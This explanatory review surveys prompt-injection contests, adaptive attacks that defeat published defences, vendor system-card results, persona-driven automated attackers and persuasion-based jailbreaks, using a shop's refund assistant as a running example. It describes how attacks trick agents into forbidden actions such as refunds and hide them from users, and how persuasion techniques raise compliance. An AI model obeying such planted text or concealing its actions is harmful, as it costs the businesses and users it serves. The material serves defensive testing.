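Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest, with 0.5%. These rates would be higher without the concealment condition. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the reply check. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts in which it acted passed the check, so it must have carried out the action in about 2% of all attempts. If an email tricks a shop's assistant into paying a refund, the shop loses the money whether or not the reply mentions it, so the 2% is a better starting point for estimating the shop's risk than the 0.5%. Even 2% may be too low, because contestants chose which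 attempts to send to the judges and probably held back some in which the agent acted but gave the attack away.

Contestants also knew more than a real attacker would. They could read the whole conversation up to the gap, see which tools the agent had used so far, and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would need to find out separately what contestants were shown, and call their results "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability". But more skilled attackers could succeed more often, since a contest reveals only the attacks that somebody thought of. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who sends a second email after seeing what the first one did.

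### The agent red teaming challenge

An earlier Gray Swan contest, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, also included direct attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules. Automated judges made the initial decisions, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes handled appeals.

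Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as granting an undeserved refund.

| What the agent did | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a forbidden objective | 7.0% | Not tested |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
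| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These figures suggest that a stranger's email is a bigger risk to the shop than the refund fraudster in the chat window. One plausible reason for the gap is that developers had trained models more to refuse users than to distrust tool results. But contestants chose their targets, so the columns don't show the same people attacking the same tasks, and some of the gap may come from easier scenarios.

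### What the success rates divide by

Both contests produced a rate of about 3% and a rate of about 13%, depending on what goes under the line.

| Contest | Successes | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 8,648 | 271,588 attempts | 3.2% |
| Arena | 8,648 | 67,634 submissions | 12.8% |
| 2025 challenge | about 62,000 | about 1.8 million attempts | 3.4% |
| 2025 challenge | about 62,000 | user sessions | 12.7% |

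In the Arena, an attempt was one try against one model, and a submission was an attempt that the contestant sent to the judges after reading the agent's response. The 12.8% rate therefore depends partly on how well contestants recognised successes. If they had submitted only when they were sure, the rate would have been much higher against the same models.

Zou and colleagues calculate their 12.7%, 27.1% and 5.7% rates per session, and a session can contain several attempts. If the 12.7% is a simple ratio, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging 3.7 attempts each. Per attempt, their contest and the Arena differ by only 0.2 percentage points, although comparing the 12.7% with the Arena's 3.2% would suggest that agents had become four times as safe in a year. Even the per-attempt comparison means little because the models, scenarios and conditions for success all changed.

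Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (four others belonged to a pilot round), or 35%, although only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rate per attempt is closer to what one hostile email might achieve, while the rate per scenario describes what many people together achieved in about 12,000 tries.

The choice of attacks also affects a test's results. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, five times the model's rate in the contest, because the rerun left out attacks that had failed. Only 44 attacks in the set had broken Opus 4.5, but they worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. If the shop can collect only a few attacks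 for its own tests, it should take them from contests against the models that are hardest to break.

### What happens over many attempts

The earlier sum for the refund fraudster's hundred attempts has a general form. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100) of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts against Opus 4.5, given its 0.5% attack success rate. Ten attempts against Gemini, with its 8.5% rate, would give a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10).

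Zou and colleagues built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from 4,700 strong attacks in their contest and ran them on 19 models. One query broke a model in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten queries broke most models in nearly all of them. This fits fairly well with treating each query as an independent attempt, since a 20% chance of success per query gives an 89% chance of at least one success in ten.

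It works less well for a stronger model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three points from a Gray Swan benchmark, probably ART, which has its own section in Anthropic's system card for the model. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
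| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but badly wrong at a hundred, probably mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose the shop's assistant has ten tasks that an email could disrupt. Attacks on one task succeed 10% of the time and attacks on the other nine never succeed, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks a task at random and sends a hundred emails targeting it has about a 10% chance of success, but the formula gives 63%. An attacker who can try all ten tasks will almost certainly find the vulnerable one.

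Attempts by the same person also tend to fail together because people reuse ideas, and contestants vary in skill. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the Arena's activity, and one contestant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A contestant with such a template can produce dozens of successes, which raises the success rate per attempt without showing that anyone else would have found the template.

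Attackers can learn from each refusal and improve their next attempt. The Arena results show little sign of this overall. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, apart from a few sudden rises when contestants seem to have found an effective approach and reused it. Some individuals may still have improved, but a steady arrival of newcomers could hide this in the total.

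Chance also affects whether a single attack succeeds. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The shop could therefore block an email one day and fall for an identical copy the next. A test that sends each attack only once will miss some attacks that would succeed on another try.

### Defences that had looked strong

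An attacker can adapt to a defence as well as to a model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reportedly stopped nearly all fixed or weak attacks. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, using programs that propose attacks, score the results and revise the best candidates. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

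The defences used extra wording in the prompt, further training on known attacks, separate models that detect attacks, or checks meant to be secret from attackers. One model with further training let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adapted ones.

The table gives some AgentDojo results for two models. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and PIGuard is a detector. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls. The automated search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

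| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini: fixed attack | Gemini: automated search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini show the problem with static attack sets most clearly. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so even an ineffective defence would have got a perfect score. The search found a successful attack in three quarters of the undefended scenarios.

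Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompt wording make a model no more robust. The table's Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Results vary a lot between runs, so the drop may be partly luck, and the authors expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard gave the lowest success rate against Gemini, but few shops would accept its effect on the agent, which could no longer complete almost half the tasks it could otherwise do.

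These experiments test whether an attack exists, not how hard it would be for a real attacker to find. They deliberately give the attacker plenty of computing power. When the program attacked detectors, it also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which an email sender would not see. In one case, against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search's success rate rose from 76% with no information about the defence to 95% with a full description.

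The number of queries is more useful to the shop. The search typically needed 58 queries when it succeeded against the undefended GPT-5 Mini. If the shop closes an account after five failures, an attacker using the chat window would need 12 accounts to send that many queries, and another way to judge which failures came close.

The 12 defences also exclude CaMeL and similar designs, an important type in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attacks could not succeed in most of their scenarios. These designs suit fewer tasks, as CaMeL's zero utility on AgentDyn shows. Still, the paper's results are evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise an attack, but not against limits such as a refund ceiling.

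### People compared with programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the automated search had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. Participants collectively succeeded on all 29, whereas the search succeeded on 69% of them.

This compares a crowd with a single run of one program. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Several runs of the program might well have closed the gap with the crowd. The claim that people beat every challenge also seems to conflict with the paper's results for a travel task, which list a 0.0% success rate for GPT-5, though a few successes among thousands of tries would round to that figure.

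Comparing the same tasks with and without a defence shows how unreliable contest success rates can be. On one task, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. For Grok 4, the rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. It seems unlikely that Spotlighting made one model so much easier to attack and the other so much harder. Perhaps more skilled people spent more time on one version of the task, or somebody found a good attack and resubmitted shorter versions of it, which the prizes encouraged. To learn whether a new filter helps, the shop would have to assign testers at random to versions with and without it and give them equal time.

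An automated attack program is useful to a company with a limited budget because it can run again the next day with the same effort, but people are still better at finding attacks that nobody has programmed.

### Contest attacks in 2026 system cards

Developers now use attacks from these contests to test new models. Anthropic announced in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it had retired ART, on which its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic instead used a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Arena with 28 new scenarios. The benchmark's builders chose attacks that worked on several models.

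An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5. The chance was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5, two other Claude models, and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, it ranged from 20.0% for Sol, the most capable, to 43.9% for Luna, about 22 times the figure for Opus 5.

The comparison comes from Anthropic, whose models did best. The test put Anthropic at a disadvantage in one way, because it ran its own models without extra safeguards while rivals' public services may have included some. But Anthropic may have benefited from the first Arena, after which Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. Developers may have used these attacks to train later models, and contestants' new attacks may resemble their old ones. OpenAI and Meta also took part, though, so this alone would not explain the gap.

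When replayed, these contest attacks are a static set, so the 15 attempts on Opus 5 used 15 old attacks that nobody had adapted to it. Successes also accumulate more slowly than the formula for independent attempts predicts. Single attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would give a 38% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

Anthropic therefore also ran adaptive tests. It tested coding and computer use with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, at 200 attempts per scenario. It tested browser use with attacks by professional red teamers, at 10 attempts per scenario. The table shows the results with reasoning enabled and without extra safeguards.

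| Model | Contest attacks: success within 15 attempts | Coding: scenarios broken | Computer use: scenarios broken | Browser: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

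Sonnet 5 did worst on the contest attacks and best in coding and in the browser. Mythos 5 nearly matched Opus 5 on the contest attacks, but attackers succeeded against it in more than half of the browser scenarios. Because the ranking changes with the type of task, the shop needs to choose a backbone model using results for the kind of work its assistant does. Even the closest column covers tasks that differ from the shop's own.

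The computer-use result for Opus 5 shows why the formula fails. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about one in 13 attempts worked. If every attempt had an independent 0.54% chance of success, Shade would have broken about 66% of the scenarios within 200 tries each.

In the coding column, "adaptive" means that Shade had improved its attacks against earlier models and then used them on the new ones in the same scenarios. Opus 5 may have done better than older models partly because Shade had never refined its attacks against it. Anthropic had previously reported a live contest in which people attacked its newest model directly, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when the card appeared.

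Results for Anthropic's Opus models have improved quickly. According to VentureBeat, attackers broke Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts when it ran without safeguards. That share equals 11 of 14, so this may be the same set of scenarios in which Opus 5 later failed once. Other developers' results are harder to track over time because, as VentureBeat noted when Opus 4.8 came out, their system cards do not separate injection results by type of work as Anthropic's do.

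These tests don't settle whether reasoning protects a model. It clearly helped most models in b3, but Zou and colleagues found only a marginal benefit for one model in their contest and almost none for another. With reasoning, the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Whether the attacker adapts can't fully explain the mixed results, since the effect changes direction within one model.

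Extra safeguards made a more consistent difference in the browser. Anthropic's strongest set checks incoming text for injections and separately blocks dangerous actions. With it on, attackers broke Opus 4.8 in one of the 129 scenarios and the three other models in none. However, this test allowed attackers only 10 tries per scenario, and the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' study also looked strong until a program made hundreds of tries against them.

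### Whether contestants resemble criminals

Prize rules influence what contestants do. The 2025 challenge rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest attack on each challenge. A thief has no reason to care about length and would rather have one dependable attack than 50 variations.

The Arena paid less than $5 per success on average and the 2025 challenge less than $3, although the best contestants earned far more. A £20 refund is worth more than either average. Money alone therefore doesn't make contestants more determined than a fraudster, but reputation and enjoyment may keep them trying long after a fraudster would have moved to an easier shop.

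The biggest difference is that a contestant loses almost nothing by failing, while a real attacker risks being noticed. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its adaptive tests. The Arena's concealment condition represents part of this risk, because the user must not notice the attack. It doesn't represent the risk that the shop's staff could find the refund in the accounts the next morning, even if the assistant's reply looked innocent.

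Contestants study one target closely and get credit for originality, which makes them more like the researchers behind EchoLeak than the criminals who uploaded hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. But criminals can copy a published attack they could not have invented. Dziemian and colleagues tried to limit this by publishing only 95 successful attacks, all against the open Qwen model and none effective against any closed model.

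The Arena's records also contain some evidence about persuasion, because a language model labelled the techniques in each attempt. About 111,000 attempts, or 41%, impersonated an authority or the user, and 3.4% of those succeeded. Only 1,152 used emotional appeals, and 1.6% of those (about 18) succeeded. Attempts used about four techniques on average, so a success can't be credited to any one of them. The low success rate for emotional appeals is also weak evidence about whether the refund fraudster's hard-luck story would work, because Arena contestants wrote text for an agent to find and never talked to it.

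The shop could simulate its own attackers more closely by running a small contest on a private copy of the assistant. It could invite people who have worked in customer service as well as security researchers, show them only what a customer sees, and pay them a share of any refund they obtain. The shop would keep its usual monitoring on, and a contestant's turn would end if their account was closed. Dividing the number of successful accounts by the number opened would give the shop a rate to compare with its refund records.

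## Automated attackers given a persona

The search programs that Nasr and colleagues used revised text until it worked, regardless of who might plausibly have sent it. Real attackers differ in what they want and how they write, so several research teams now give the attacking model a persona, a description of the person it should play.

### How the loop works

A language model receives the persona and an objective, such as getting an undeserved refund, and writes a test message in the persona's style. The software sends the message to the target and passes the reply to a judge, usually another language model. Some systems then start again with a fresh message. Others are adaptive and return the reply and the judge's score to the attacking model so that it can revise the message.

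The shop could run this loop with two personas, a student short of money and a retired teacher who hates waste. The student might send two hurried lines about a broken lamp, while the teacher might send a formal complaint. If the assistant refused one and paid the other, a fixed attack script would not reveal it.

### PersonaTeaming

In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests to fit combinations of a risk category and an attack style. They wrote four personas by hand: a political strategist and a historical revisionist to represent expert red-teamers, and a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor to represent everyday users. In other runs, a language model invented personas and rated how well each suited the request. The program replaced the current persona if the new one was rated at least as high.

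Each condition produced 2,000 messages. GPT-4o wrote the messages, replied to them as the target and judged its own replies. The team measured variety as one minus the word overlap between messages, so a higher score means less repetition. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) then tested six target models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families.

| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success, GPT-4o (2025) | Variety (2025) | Mean success, six models (2026) | Mean variety (2026) |
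|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | about 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated everyday users | 15% | 0.67 | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The expert personas raised the success rate in both studies. The two handwritten everyday-user personas did slightly better than no persona against GPT-4o but slightly worse across the six models, where the stay-at-home mother persona also made the messages less varied. Generated everyday-user personas produced the most varied messages but raised the success rate only slightly.

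In the 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes attacks succeed, while details such as age and family situation make them varied. The evidence for this is thin, because the expert personas also differ from the everyday users in occupation and skill. The revisionist persona tended to set requests in earlier eras. RainbowPlus already had this tactic among its attack styles, and the tactic's vocabulary dominated its successful messages even without personas. The best persona may therefore simply have steered the program towards one effective tactic. Giving the yoga instructor persona the revisionist's motive, but not the history, would help separate the two explanations.

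The persona generator also does not factor in how common such a person is or whether they would ever attack the target. *AutoRed* (2025), which describes another persona-guided generator, reports that about 19% of its most successful personas worked in construction. That share depends on which personas the program tried, so it does not show how many real attacks construction workers carry out.

The 2026 version has an interface where people write the personas and edit the resulting messages. Eleven practitioners who test AI systems tried it. Ten wrote a persona about themselves, usually including hobbies and background, but they focused on skills when describing someone else. Some were also more willing to pursue harmful requests when acting as someone else.

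Participants who edited more messages had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The second correlation doesn't show that extra personas do harm, because the session lasted about half an hour and time spent on personas left less for editing. One participant thought most messages sounded like an outsider describing a group instead of a member speaking.

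Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their method is "not designed to realistically emulate" what red-teamers with these backgrounds would do. In 2026, Deng and colleagues called identity "part of the test condition, not part of the threat model". They want to know whether a model is equally safe no matter who seems to be writing. The shop can test that by sending the same unjustified claim twice, once in the style of a retired teacher and once in the style of someone still learning English. If the assistant pays only one of the two claims, it has a fault, even if no real fraudster writes that way.

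### Persona-conditioned adversarial prompting

In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that personas let a program explore realistic attacks. They start from Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which develops several messages at once. In each round, the attacking model writes three variations of every remaining message, a filter removes those that have drifted off the subject, and a judge scores the target's replies from 0 to 10. The ten messages with the highest-scoring replies go on to the next round. The search ends when a reply scores 10 or after ten rounds.

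The new method runs six such searches in parallel. Each search has its own persona, such as a student, a doctor or a malicious actor, a version of the goal rewritten to fit that persona, and two strategies from a list of twelve that includes role-play, persuasion and misspelling. The test used 50 harmful goals against GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The last two columns below show the number of working messages divided by the number of queries.

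| Attacking model | Goals achieved: TAP | Goals achieved: new method | Queries per goal: TAP | Queries per goal: new method | Working messages per 100 queries: TAP | Working messages per 100 queries: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 97.3% | 56 | 90 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 98.7% | 37 | 169 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 98.0% | 69 | 136 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
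| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 100% | 30 | 88 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 99.3% | 53 | 99 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Six searches have more chances to succeed than one, which makes the high success rates less impressive. If attempts were independent, six ordinary TAP searches with Llama, without personas, would achieve a goal with probability 1 − 0.423^6, or about 99%. The true figure would be lower because goals differ in difficulty. Morasso and colleagues estimated the efficiency of several parallel TAP searches by extrapolation, but running them would have been a better control.

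The personas also contributed less than the headline result suggests. With Llama, adding strategies alone accounted for 34.7 of the 39.6 percentage points gained, while adding personas alone mainly increased the number of working messages, by 1.42 per goal. With Granite 3.3, adding both cut the yield per query by more than half, probably because a small model given more personas tends to repeat itself.

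TAP's successful messages relied heavily on role-play, while the new method's were spread much more evenly across the strategies. Even coverage helps find gaps in a defence, but there is no reason to think that real attackers use every strategy equally often. Contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for example, impersonated somebody far more often than they appealed to emotion. A realistic simulation would have to be similarly uneven.

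Variety is more clearly useful in training, where the personas don't need to resemble real people. Morasso and colleagues trained small add-ons for three models on 300 of the successful messages. Before training, the models caught between 26% and 36% of the harmful requests in another collection; afterward, they caught at least 96%. When the persona attacks ran again, two of the models resisted much better, but the third, Llama 3.1 8B, improved only slightly.

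### Simulated clients in counselling

A persona fits more naturally when the application expects a particular kind of user. *Do No Harm* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates clients who try to get a counselling model to endorse or assist self-harm, disordered eating and similar behaviour. The person most at risk is therefore the client, who in real life might be a vulnerable user with no intention of attacking anything.

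Their program takes client profiles and style examples from counselling dialogues, and expresses the harmful objective as a symptom, such as catastrophic thinking. During the conversation, an evaluator scores the model's replies, and the simulated client switches among seeking reassurance, appealing to expertise, presenting the harmful wish as rational, and speaking in metaphors.

The team tested eight models, two of them specialised in counselling. As judged by GPT-4o, between 71% and 89% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, while none of four rival methods exceeded 66% on any model. A second measure, which counted every reply except a refusal as a success, put the rate at 67% to 88%. That rule is harsh for counselling, where a cautious reply to someone in distress may be better than a refusal.

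Personas mattered more here than in Morasso and colleagues' experiment. On Crispers-7B, one of the counselling models, the attack success rate under the GPT-4o judge fell from 81% to 26% without the persona stage and to 47% without the adaptive approaches. But the persona stage also supplied the example dialogues and converted the objective into a symptom, so removing it took away much more than an identity. A distressed client also has an obvious reason to talk to a counselling model, while a doctor or student has to explain a harmful request to a general chatbot. The shop assistant is closer to the counselling case, since disappointed customers are among its expected users.

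The simulation also revealed failures that a list of forbidden requests would miss. In 26.9% of the successful attacks, the judge marked the reply unsafe because the model had affirmed harmful behaviour or posed as a clinician, even though it gave no harmful information and did not comply with the request.

Xu and colleagues did test realism. Three annotators with clinical experience compared pairs of messages without knowing which method had produced them, and chose the one that sounded more like a distressed client. They picked the simulated client's message in 96.4% of 28 comparisons. However, the other messages came from rival attack methods, and some read like instructions to a computer. The annotators never compared the simulated clients with real ones. The personas may not derive from real clients either, because the paper's ethics statement rules out any use of therapy transcripts.

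The team also cites low perplexity, which means that a text is easy for a language model to predict. Messages from the simulated clients averaged below 20, well under the threshold of 100 that one common filter uses, so the filter would not catch them. But real people in distress may write less predictably than a language model does, so a low score could count against realism.

### Simulated attackers and simulated people

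*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents SE-VSim, a simulation of social engineering (deceiving people into giving up information). One language model poses as a recruiter, journalist or funding agency on a professional network, and a second plays the person being targeted. Because the second model represents a person rather than an LLM application, the shop can't use the success rates to judge its assistant.

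The attackers sought personal details, financial information or intellectual property. Each of the nine combinations of role and target information had 100 malicious conversations and 50 harmless ones, for a total of 1,350 conversations. The victims had high or low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Two people and GPT-4o-mini rated each malicious conversation as unsuccessful, partly successful (for instance, when the attacker gained trust but little information) or highly successful, and their ratings agreed well.

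Highly agreeable and highly conscientious victims were the most vulnerable. Kumarage and colleagues argue that the simulation is realistic because these patterns match earlier research on people. The match is weak evidence because they also cite research linking low conscientiousness to falling for phishing, so the literature could have supported either result. The victim model was told to be agreeable or conscientious and had presumably learned from its training data how people expect such characters to behave, so it may have reproduced the stereotype whether or not it is true.

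*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that simulated users behave like real people. It found that simulated users often applied security rules too strictly or behaved in idealised ways. In one test, real people disclosed more when they had explicit control over their information, but some simulated users disclosed less.

The check on SE-VSim also concerns only the victims. Nobody compared the simulated recruiters with the messages of actual fraudsters.

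### What a persona leaves unchanged

None of these studies compares its attackers with documented threat actors. They measure how often attacks work and how much the attacks differ from one another, and an attack can score well on both without resembling anything a criminal has tried. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) comes closer in design because its agents' personas are drawn from threat intelligence, but those agents attack ordinary IT infrastructure instead of LLM applications.

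The attacker profile shows how much a persona can leave out.

| | PersonaTeaming | Persona-conditioned prompting | Counselling clients | SE-VSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Harmful output, from a list of requests | Harmful output, rewritten to suit each persona | Endorsement of or help with harmful behaviour | Sensitive information |
| Access | Messages to a model | Messages to a model | Conversation with a model | Conversation with a simulated person |
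| Knowledge | Whatever the attacking model knows | The same, plus a score for every reply | The same, plus a score for every reply | The role, the goal and the conversation so far |
| Resources | 2,000 messages per condition in 2025 | About 90 to 170 queries per goal | A 70-billion-parameter model that tries several wordings | One conversation of fixed length |
| Constraints | No penalty for failure | Must stay on the subject | Must stay in character | Must keep up the pretence |

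Within each study, the personas change the attacker's style and sometimes its goal, while the other fields stay almost the same. For example, the yoga instructor and political strategist personas get the same number of messages, and neither can lose an account. The simulated client sees a numerical score after each sentence, which no real client does.

It is also hard to set an attacker's skill by describing it in a persona. Without any personas, replacing Granite 4.0 H Tiny with Kimi K2.5 raised TAP's success rate from 41% to 94%, so much of an attacker's ability comes from the model playing the part. If the shop tells a strong model that it is a fraudster with little technical skill, the model may write clumsily but still choose tactics that such a fraudster would not think of. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that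 models guided only by a prompt struggle to keep to an assigned goal or profile.

The shop should therefore enforce most of the profile in software. The test program would give the attacking model two accounts, show it only the published returns policy and the assistant's replies, and close an account after five failures. It would end the attack when the effort was no longer worth £20. The persona would determine only what the fraudster asks for and how. These limits would make the test match more of the fraudster's circumstances, but the attacking model could still behave unlike a real fraudster.

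### How to test for likeness

Research on ordinary users offers a model for such a check. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. It scored the simulators on an index of how closely their behaviour and feedback resembled those of real users. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style and rarely frustrated, which made the agents they talked to look better than they were. A simulated fraudster with the same faults might politely accept a first refusal when a real one would keep arguing.

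For attackers, the study would first need recorded attacks, including failed ones. The shop could take these from its logs of refused refunds, after removing customers' personal details. It would have to withhold some records from whoever writes the personas, so that the simulation couldn't score well by copying them. As with incident records, a match would show only that the simulation resembles fraudsters who were detected. If the shop had too few records, it could run a small contest in which people attack its assistant, and use their attempts as a second-best comparison.

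The next requirement is a blinded comparison. Staff who handle fraud would see a real and a simulated conversation about similar claims, in the same format, and say which was real. If they could not tell the difference, they would be right about half the time. With only 28 pairs, as in the counselling study, a score near half would prove little, because guessing would usually give a score anywhere from 32% to 68%. With 400 pairs, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%.

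Passing this test would not be enough, because a program that tells the same believable story every time could fool staff who see one pair at a time. The study also needs a measure of likeness between whole groups. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* compares the distributions of real and simulated behaviour for ordinary users. One simple measure of this kind is:

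distance = ½ × sum over all behaviours of |share among real attackers − share among simulated attackers|

The distance runs from 0, when the two groups behave in the same proportions, to 1, when they have no behaviour in common. Suppose 60% of real fraudsters claim damage, 30% claim that the parcel never came and 10% pretend to be a manager, while for simulated fraudsters the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5. Two random halves of the real records would also differ a little by chance, and that difference is the smallest distance the shop could reasonably hope for.

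The same calculation works for how many messages an attacker sends before giving up, how much they request and how they change their story after a refusal. These behaviors matter more than spelling or tone for predicting losses. A test using a simulated fraudster who sounds exactly like a student but never gives up would overestimate how much students could take from the shop.

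## Experiments in the psychological manipulation of language models

A persona determines who a simulated attacker is and how they write, but not how they get a reluctant target to agree. Psychological manipulation tests measure whether a model complies more often when a prompt uses techniques that work on people, such as flattery or a claim of authority. The tests could help simulate an attacker like the refund fraudster.

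### Where the techniques come from

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups many ways of gaining agreement into seven principles of influence: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (the tendency to copy others) and unity (a sense of shared identity).

Some techniques depend on the order of requests. Foot-in-the-door starts with a small, easy request and then moves to a bigger one, relying on commitment. Door-in-the-face starts with a request so large that the target refuses, then retreats to a smaller one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that half of the people in the original field experiment agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews of many experiments found a reliable but small effect. The refund fraudster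 could use this technique by demanding £200 in compensation, then offering to settle for £20.

The Persuasion Knowledge Model (Friestad and Wright, 1994) holds that people learn how persuasion works and use that knowledge to recognise and resist it. Once a customer realises that a compliment is a sales tactic, they interpret it differently and may be put off by it. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) concludes from this that a persuader has to keep track of how the target interprets each message, which no fixed text can do.

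In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng, Lin and colleagues used research on persuasion to test models. They compiled a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques and used it to reword harmful requests. PsychJail also uses 40 techniques, ranging from logical appeals and evidence to false promises and social punishment.

Zeng and colleagues applied each technique in a single message. That suits a logical appeal but not door-in-the-face, in which the target must refuse a large request before the persuader makes a smaller one. Jordan notes that door-in-the-face came near the bottom of their ranking, but the target had never refused anything, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well the technique works as people use it.

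### The "Call Me A Jerk" experiment

A persuasive attack can succeed for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as its length or the setting it describes. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro, Cialdini and colleagues (2025) tried to rule these out by pairing each persuasive request with a control of similar length, tone and context.

The team asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, an anaesthetic that they describe as a regulated drug. With two requests, seven principles and two versions of each, there were 28 conditions. The team ran 1,000 conversations in each, 28,000 in total. They used a language model to judge whether each reply complied and checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

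Compliance averaged 33.3% in the controls and 72.0% with persuasion. The second column below describes the insult requests.

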